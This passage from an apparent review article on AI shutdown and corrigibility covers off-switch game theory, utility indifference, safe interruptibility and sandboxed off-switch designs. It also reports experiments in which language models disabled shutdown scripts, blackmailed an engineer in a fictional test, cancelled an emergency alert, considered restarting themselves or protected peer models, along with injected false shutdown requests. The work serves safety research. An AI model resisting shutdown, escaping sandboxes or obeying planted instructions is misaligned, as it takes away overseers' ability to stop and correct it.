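over the better of acting and switching itself off. Here *k* is the average rate at which the overseer's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and *q* is the probability that the overseer overrules the program's own best guess. The first term is the benefit of the overseer's judgement. The second is what the program would lose if the overseer overruled it at random. For a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, *k* is tiny and the car has little doubt about what to do, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

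Designers can't solve the problem by making a program as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a program with too much uncertainty defers more to the person it serves but produces less value for them. The loss is larger when the program has more actions to choose from.

### Where the game's assumptions fail

Later work has extended the game to a wider range of overseers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the program might have and any distribution of human irrationality, and reduces the program's choice to five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that models of this kind represent an irrational person as someone who tries to get the worst result. They assume instead that people reason sensibly within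 limits, and prove that the program will stay under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best estimate.

The game also assumes that waiting does no harm. In the example, deferring to an overseer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 5, so if waiting reduces that value by more than 3, the program does better by acting immediately. A delay could easily do that much harm when an agent is defending a network against a fast attack.

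The program may also have sources of information other than the overseer. Suppose it can run a simulation that gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Relying on the simulation is worth 5.8, compared with 5 for deferring to the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a program might then disable its switch, collect the information and decide by itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information the program can get, as well as on how accurate its confidence is. More capable programs will probably have better sources of their own, so this incentive to defer may weaken.

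### When each side knows something different

Even a perfectly rational overseer may lack relevant facts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a program serving such an overseer can sometimes do better by avoiding the off switch.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the program doesn't. The program has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code (written for 1.0) or modern code (written for 2.0), but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

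| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow the code on version 2.0. The average value is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the program runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The program therefore serves the person better by sometimes acting without giving the person a chance to stop it.

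A more useful remedy is to let the program report which kind of code it has. The person could then refuse both harmful combinations, and always waiting would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the program can always defer without losing any value if the person knows everything the program knows or if the program can communicate it all. Extra communication never lowers the best achievable value, but if the program can still share only part of what it knows, it may defer less often than before. Giving the person more information, or the program less, can also make the program defer less often.

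These results assume a single decision and a program that shares the person's aims exactly. They show that good aims are not enough to keep an off switch usable. An operator who requires approval for every step should make sure each request contains the facts needed to judge it.

### What accepting shutdown involves

A program that stops when somebody presses a button may still have hidden the reason for pressing it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues used the word "corrigible" for a program that meets a wider set of conditions. As Thorstad lists them, the program must:

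- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break;
- preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

*Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives a formal model that separates several of these steps. The program makes an initial decision, which can influence what the human does. It then decides whether to obey the human's instruction, and finally it either shuts down or does not. It counts as shut down only if any other agents it has created have stopped too, so a program that exits but leaves a copy running on another server has not shut down.

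### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues tried to make a program indifferent to its off switch by changing how it scores outcomes. Suppose its expected score is 10 if it keeps running and 0 if somebody shuts it down. Its designers add a bonus of 10 that it receives only when somebody presses the off switch. Its expected score is then 10 either way, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

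The bonus has to match exactly what the program expects to lose by being switched off. With a bonus of 9, the program would do better by protecting itself from the button, and with a bonus of 11 it would do better by getting the button pressed. The program's expectations can change, so the designers need a rule that recalculates the bonus whenever they do.

Even a perfect match gives the program no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button takes one second from the program's main task, the program will neglect it, which violates the condition about repairing safety measures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach at best leaves a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot doesn't treat a press as evidence that something is wrong, as the program in their own game does.

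### Safe interruptibility

Frequent stops can also teach a program to avoid the people who stop it. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for using a short corridor and 7 for using a long one, where nobody interrupts it. Staff in the short corridor make it turn back half the time, and it earns nothing when they do. If the robot learns from its actual results, it will value the short corridor at an average of 5 points and choose the long one.

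In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied learning methods that avoid this effect, and called the property safe interruptibility. They treated an interruption as temporarily forcing the program to behave differently. Whether the program learns from the interruption depends on its learning rule.

- An *off-policy* rule can learn about one way of behaving while the program follows another. Q-learning, for example, values a step by the best action available afterwards, even if an interruption forces a different one. It is already safely interruptible.
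- An *on-policy* rule learns the value of what the program actually does, interruptions included. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, works this way and needs a small modification.

The result holds only if the robot runs without interruption often enough to learn that the short corridor is worth 10 when nobody intervenes.

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from biasing what a program learns, but it gives the program no reason to accept them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that Orseau and Armstrong asked when interruptions leave learning undisturbed, not when the best behaviour includes letting people turn the program off. A program that can predict how its off switch works may still find a way to disable it.

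### Incomplete preferences

Thornley has proved a theorem that shows why it is hard to keep a program indifferent to being switched off. Under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, a program that prefers its shutdown button to be pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. A program that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

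One assumption is that the program cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad argues that this leaves out the effect of a request. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down gives a program evidence that continuing could be harmful, and a program that respects people's wishes may prefer to obey. This is a good reply if the program already respects people's wishes, but designers want an off switch partly because they may have failed to instil that respect.

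Thornley proposes giving the program incomplete preferences. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will choose whichever pays a pound more, but someone who can't rank them, perhaps because one is in music and the other in law, may remain undecided after the pound is added. Similarly, a program that doesn't rank running for a short time against running for a long time would be hard to sway toward either with a small incentive.

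In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be shut down at noon, after filing 10 documents, or at six, after filing 20. It could guarantee that it runs until six by disabling the button, but this would take the time needed to file one document. An ordinary agent would do this, because 19 documents are better than an average of 15. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same shutdown time. Tampering would leave it with 9 documents instead of 10 at noon, or 19 instead of 20 at six, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected value while ignoring how its actions change the probability of each run length.

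Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way, according to Thorstad. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button that changed how long the run lasted. The reward discouraged them from always choosing the same length. They learned to choose the available lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

Thorstad objects that an agent that gives no weight to how long it runs can waste a lot of value. If it could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, and chose each length half the time, it would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would always get 100. An operator could avoid much of this loss by setting the length of the run instead of leaving it to the agent. That doesn't help when the agent has to keep itself working, for example by charging its battery, because the agent has no preference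 for lasting longer.

A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises the further concern that an agent with no preference between two plans might still settle on one in which it keeps the button unpressed and prevents its operators from changing that. Thornley's condition is meant to stop an agent from sacrificing anything to do this. It is unknown whether training can produce agents that reliably meet the condition in the real world, and results from small grids are weak evidence.

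### Giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues suggest ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction above everything else. In an ordinary scoring system, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty for ignoring the instruction. If the penalty is 1,000, a program that expects to gain 1,001 by continuing will ignore the instruction. They remove this possibility by having the program compare options by obedience first and consider the task only to break ties.

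How a program ranks being on and being off has to depend on what the person says. A program that always ranked being off higher would never do any work, while one that always ranked being on higher would resist being switched off. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this simple idea is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

Absolute priority also causes trouble when the program is uncertain. If one plan lowers the chance of disobeying a future instruction by one in a billion, the program must choose that plan, even if it ruins the task. The program might spend all its time checking whether the button works. Ignoring very small differences would avoid this, but the designers would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience is acceptable.

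### Making shutdown the primary goal

Conitzer takes the opposite approach and gives the AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its secondary goal. A system too weak to bring about its own shutdown works on the task, while one powerful enough to be dangerous switches itself off. Conitzer credits earlier versions of the idea to Martin and colleagues and to Goldstein and Robinson.

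His design puts one sandbox inside another, with a simple and reliable off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the AI escape it and reach the switch. For example, the designers could create a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the internet, or learned to manipulate someone into opening the site, it could use that ability to shut itself down, which is its primary goal. To catch skill at manipulation, the designers could also put the switch behind a set of puzzles about other people's thoughts, as long as the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person.

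Conitzer describes several ways in which this could fail. The AI might destroy much else in shutting itself down, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. It might also delay while it changes the world to make shutdown more certain. The goal therefore has to be a quick shutdown through the switch, and that goal is difficult to specify exactly. The AI might also misbehave on purpose to get people to switch it off.

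He shows that the design would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try a more powerful one.
3. That system leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch immediately.
4. Developers then stop building more powerful systems.

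The first assumption holds only if designers foresee every dangerous ability, and a sudden jump in ability would violate the second. The fourth may be the least realistic. A company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the model does its work, which would defeat the purpose. A model might also work well for years and discover a way to switch itself off only after people have come to depend on it.

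One advantage of the design is that developers can add it to other safeguards. Conitzer presents it as one tool among several and warns that it shouldn't make anyone confident about building more powerful systems.

### Applying these models to language models

All these designs describe a program whose preferences its designers can set or at least shape. A language model has no list of goals in its weights that an engineer could read and edit, so its developers can't simply add a bonus for being shut down, as utility indifference requires. They can only train the model and then observe what it does.

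An instruction is a poor substitute, because a language model's training also influences its output. Conitzer gives the example of a model that has learned to complete every objective. If its user makes shutdown the primary objective and useful work the secondary one, it may postpone the shutdown until the work is done. Training can also produce a model that seems to pursue the right goal when its developers test it but behaves differently elsewhere, much like Ofria's organisms.

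Common training methods also discard information that the off-switch game depends on. Benavoli and colleagues describe how developers show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. People usually have to choose even if they can't rank the answers, and may choose differently next time, which makes them look less rational than they are. The second model then typically predicts a single score with no measure of uncertainty. A language model trained on these scores may not learn when its estimate of what people want is uncertain.

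Thorstad's point about general concepts suggests a more hopeful difference. A language model has learned from human writing what a request to stop means, and may apply this in new situations. But the same writing contains many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, so a model could imitate them without having any goal that staying on would serve. In experiments, some models have interfered with shutdown in some settings.

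The goal-based models are still useful for predicting what training will encourage. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for each finished task and gives it nothing when an operator stops it. Runs in which the agent happens to disable the stop mechanism will finish more often, so training will make that behaviour more common, whether or not the agent has anything we would call a goal. Leaving the stopped runs out of the training data doesn't fix this, because the agent would still be rewarded for finishing the runs in which it disabled the mechanism. The developer has to detect the tampering and withhold the reward, and the agent will still be rewarded for any tampering the developer misses.

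## Shutdown experiments on language models

Current language models usually stop when their operator asks them to. In the broadest recent test, no model stopped every time, and the failure rate depended heavily on the task and the wording of the request.

### Asking current models to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven models with 63,000 requests to stop. They took records of agents working on software, cut each one off partway, added a request such as "Stop now, please", and had the model respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its operator. The tests covered 150 tasks, six wordings of the request and ten cutoff points in each record.

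A reply counted as resistance if the model postponed, refused or tried to carry on working. The resistance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (software faults to repair), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Some replies were empty or garbled, so the first two columns don't add up to 100%.

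| Model | Resisted, with signature check | Stopped, with signature check | Stopped, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
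| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a false shutdown request, with no signature to check, in a file or query result that the agent read. Stopping was the wrong response, because an attacker could halt an agent in the same way. Gemini almost always obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for most of the false ones, so a low resistance rate may partly mean that a model stops no matter who makes the request.

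The signature check probably helps less than it appears from the headline figures. Biyani and colleagues report that removing it raised resistance from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi. But they counted every reply without a decision as resistance when there was no check, and only those in which the model tried to keep working when there was one. It is fairer to compare how often the models clearly stopped. By that measure, the check helped six of the seven models on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek stopped less often with it, perhaps because it handled the more complicated reply format badly.

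A separate AI model sorted the resisting replies by the reasons given. On Terminal-Bench, the tested model called the request suspicious in 39% of them. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in such cases. In another 22%, the model put the task first. Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request, and on the developers' sessions 61% of resisting replies came after a successful check. In nearly a fifth of the resisting replies there, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" command, apparently by mistake.

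Resistance also depends on when a request arrives, but the direction of the effect varies. Qwen's resistance on Terminal-Bench fell from 22% near the start of the record to 3% near the end, as it called fewer requests suspicious. DeepSeek's resistance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

Biyani and colleagues also gave 19 models a single plain request to stop, without a signature check, on 50 tasks each. Seven models stopped every time, but Qwen 3.5 9B failed to stop in 78% of trials and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 44%. Anthropic's Opus 5 was among the seven, so models from the same developer can behave very differently.

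### Shutdown outside the standard tests

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays OpenAI's account of an internal model that was working as a research assistant when it read on Slack that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but decided against it. Instead it saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams said this wasn't yet misaligned behaviour, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

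This is one case that OpenAI chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. But it shows that the idea of restarting can come up in ordinary work, without a test designed to provoke it.

A model may also interfere with the shutdown of a different model. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers observed this behavior, called "peer preservation", and found that it became more common when models had information about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be copying how humans protect others. This matters for any company that uses one AI model to decide when to stop another.

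### Palisade's experiments of 2025

Much of the debate began with a simple test by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes how the researchers gave each model a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer would shut down. The researchers recorded whether the model allowed the shutdown or interfered with the shutdown program and finished the problems.

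OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of the first 100 trials. When Palisade's researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still interfered in some trials, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never interfered, with or without the instruction. Critics objected that the models had also been told to finish the problems, so Palisade tried clearer wordings. Interference became less common, but codex-mini still interfered in 47% of trials when told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

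Palisade released a fuller study on 13 September 2025, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Thorstad summarises its results for 13 models. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task brought the rate to 67%, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction brought it to 2%.

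These results are for models from 2025. xAI's Grok 4.6 resisted shutdown in under 1% of the 2026 trials with a signature check, but the two tests are too different to show how much xAI has improved its models. In a February 2026 follow-up, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a robot. As in earlier experiments, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

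Thorstad points out that Palisade studied one task in which continuing did no harm, and that once the instructions were explicit, most of the resistance came from a single model. He regards many of the other results as evidence against widespread resistance. That model's resistance is still a problem for anyone who has deployed it.

Anthropic's tests from the same year show that a model's behavior in one scenario is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Claude Opus 4, which never interfered in Palisade's test, read fictional emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in about 84% of trials, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. In a more extreme scenario, models could cancel an emergency alert for a trapped executive who intended to shut them down, and did so about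 60% of the time on average. The threats appeared when the model had no conventional way to avoid replacement, so these rates are a poor estimate of what would happen in a real office.

### The reply from Google DeepMind

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that Palisade's models had resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they built a similar test in which asking for the next problem would trigger the shutdown. They counted a trial as compliant only if Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the next problem immediately. Palisade was less strict and also counted trials in which a model looked around first and then complied.

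| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it after shutdown | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials. The third version specified what to do as well as what mattered most, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 trials each.

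Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified instructions and found that they worked less well than its own, which helps explain why the two groups got different results. It concluded that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive, because small changes in wording have large effects. It didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and it warned that its own instructions might fail in a modified test.

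Palisade's researchers largely accept the point about survival. In the discussion below their first results, they call a survival drive one hypothesis among several, and mostly not a good explanation. But they don't think ambiguity explains everything, since some models interfered with shutdown despite very clear instructions. Finding one wording that works also only partly helps an operator, who has to write the instructions before knowing which model or situation will cause trouble.

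### Three explanations and what each predicts

Models may resist shutdown because training rewarded them so consistently for finishing tasks that they treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* favours this explanation, saying that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. A second explanation is that the instructions leave the model unsure which of two requests takes priority. A third is that the model prefers to keep running, whatever its task. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test.

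| Change to the test | Training rewards finishing | Instructions are ambiguous | The model prefers to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give shutdown clear priority | Resistance falls but may persist | Resistance disappears | Little change, unless obedience outweighs the preference |
| Put the instruction where it has more authority | Little change | Resistance falls | Little change |
| Raise the stakes for the model | Little change | Little change | Resistance rises |
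| Shut down only after the task | Resistance disappears | Resistance disappears | Resistance persists |

Clearer wording nearly always reduced resistance, as expected under the second explanation. But ambiguity does not easily explain codex-mini's 47% resistance rate, because its instructions covered exactly the case of an unfinished task. That result fits the first explanation better.

News Ghana reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 72% to 97% when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. This was surprising because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. If Grok 4 had resisted only because its instructions were ambiguous, its resistance should have fallen. One possible reason for the rise is that training had taught the model to look for its task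 in the user's message, but a result for one model can't establish this.

Evidence is mixed on whether models resist shutdown more when told it is permanent. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when Palisade told them "you will never run again". A commenter on Palisade's first results added a similar line and found no appreciable rise, but had rewritten the instructions as a scoring rule that gave points for allowing shutdown. Google DeepMind also found no appreciable rise, but it had already made the priorities clear. A weak preference against shutdown might show only when the instructions are unclear. Palisade's phrase could also prompt a model to imitate stories about machines that fight for survival.

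The last change gives the best evidence against a strong preference for running. All three models in Google DeepMind's test accepted shutdown once their work was finished. Biyani and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On all three sets of tasks, resistance was lowest when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task, although the shutdown was just as final. The wordings also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

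Together, the results favour the first two explanations, which can both be true. Training may make a model tend to finish its task, and this tendency has more effect when the instructions are unclear.

Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that the theory of shutdown incentives predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task, and that instructions suppress individual cases without removing the reasoning behind them. A reply distinguished this from a general drive that would appear in any task, for which the test provides no evidence. The distinction affects the remedy, because clearer instructions may be enough for an ambiguous task, but a habit created by training calls for different training.

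### What the tests leave out

Palisade put the shutdown program on the machine that the model was using, where the model could interfere with it. The resulting rates measure how often a model interferes when it can, so they don't show how often a switch would fail if it were out of the model's reach. A stop enforced in the inference engine, as with Control Room, doesn't require the model to cooperate.

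Biyani and colleagues tested models' replies to a shutdown request and blocked every command that a model proposed, so no running process had to stop. Because their method begins when the request arrives, an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant. The models were also pursuing goals from their instructions, so the results provide little evidence about how a model would behave if training had given it a harmful goal of its own.

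Models may also recognise a test and change their behaviour. In 33% of the non-compliant trials in Google DeepMind's original version, Gemini's output included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. When Gemini was instructed in advance to allow shutdown, few trials were non-compliant, but 89% of those included such doubts. Recognising a test may have increased resistance here, because the model treated the notice as a puzzle to solve, but it could reduce resistance in other tests.

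Tests built from records of real work are harder to spot. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each record was to come from a test. The developers' sessions, with the shutdown request included, averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 the judges gave records of real use. The two benchmarks averaged 0.95 and 0.98. These scores measure how the records looked to the judges and don't establish what the tested models recognised.

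### Why a low rate still matters

Even a low resistance rate, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.3% on Terminal-Bench, makes some resistance likely across many agents. If an operator asks 1,000 agents to stop and each resists independently at that rate, about three will continue on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%.

A model that never resists shutdown in testing may still resist in use. Fable 5 resisted in none of its 3,000 trials on Terminal-Bench with the signature check. If those trials were independent, its true rate is probably below 0.1%. Even then, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents resists could be as high as 63%. But the trials covered only 50 tasks, and if resistance depended entirely on the task, the results would rule out only rates above about 6%.

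Agents that receive the same badly worded request may also fail together. In Terminal-Bench trials without a signature check, Fable 5 failed to stop 4% of the time when the request came from a human overseer, but 70% of the time when the request began with a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. Kimi took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing in one reply, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". If an operator sent that warning to 1,000 copies of Fable 5, most of them could keep working. Operators therefore need a way to force a model to stop when it doesn't comply with a request, as SIGKILL does for a process that ignores SIGTERM.
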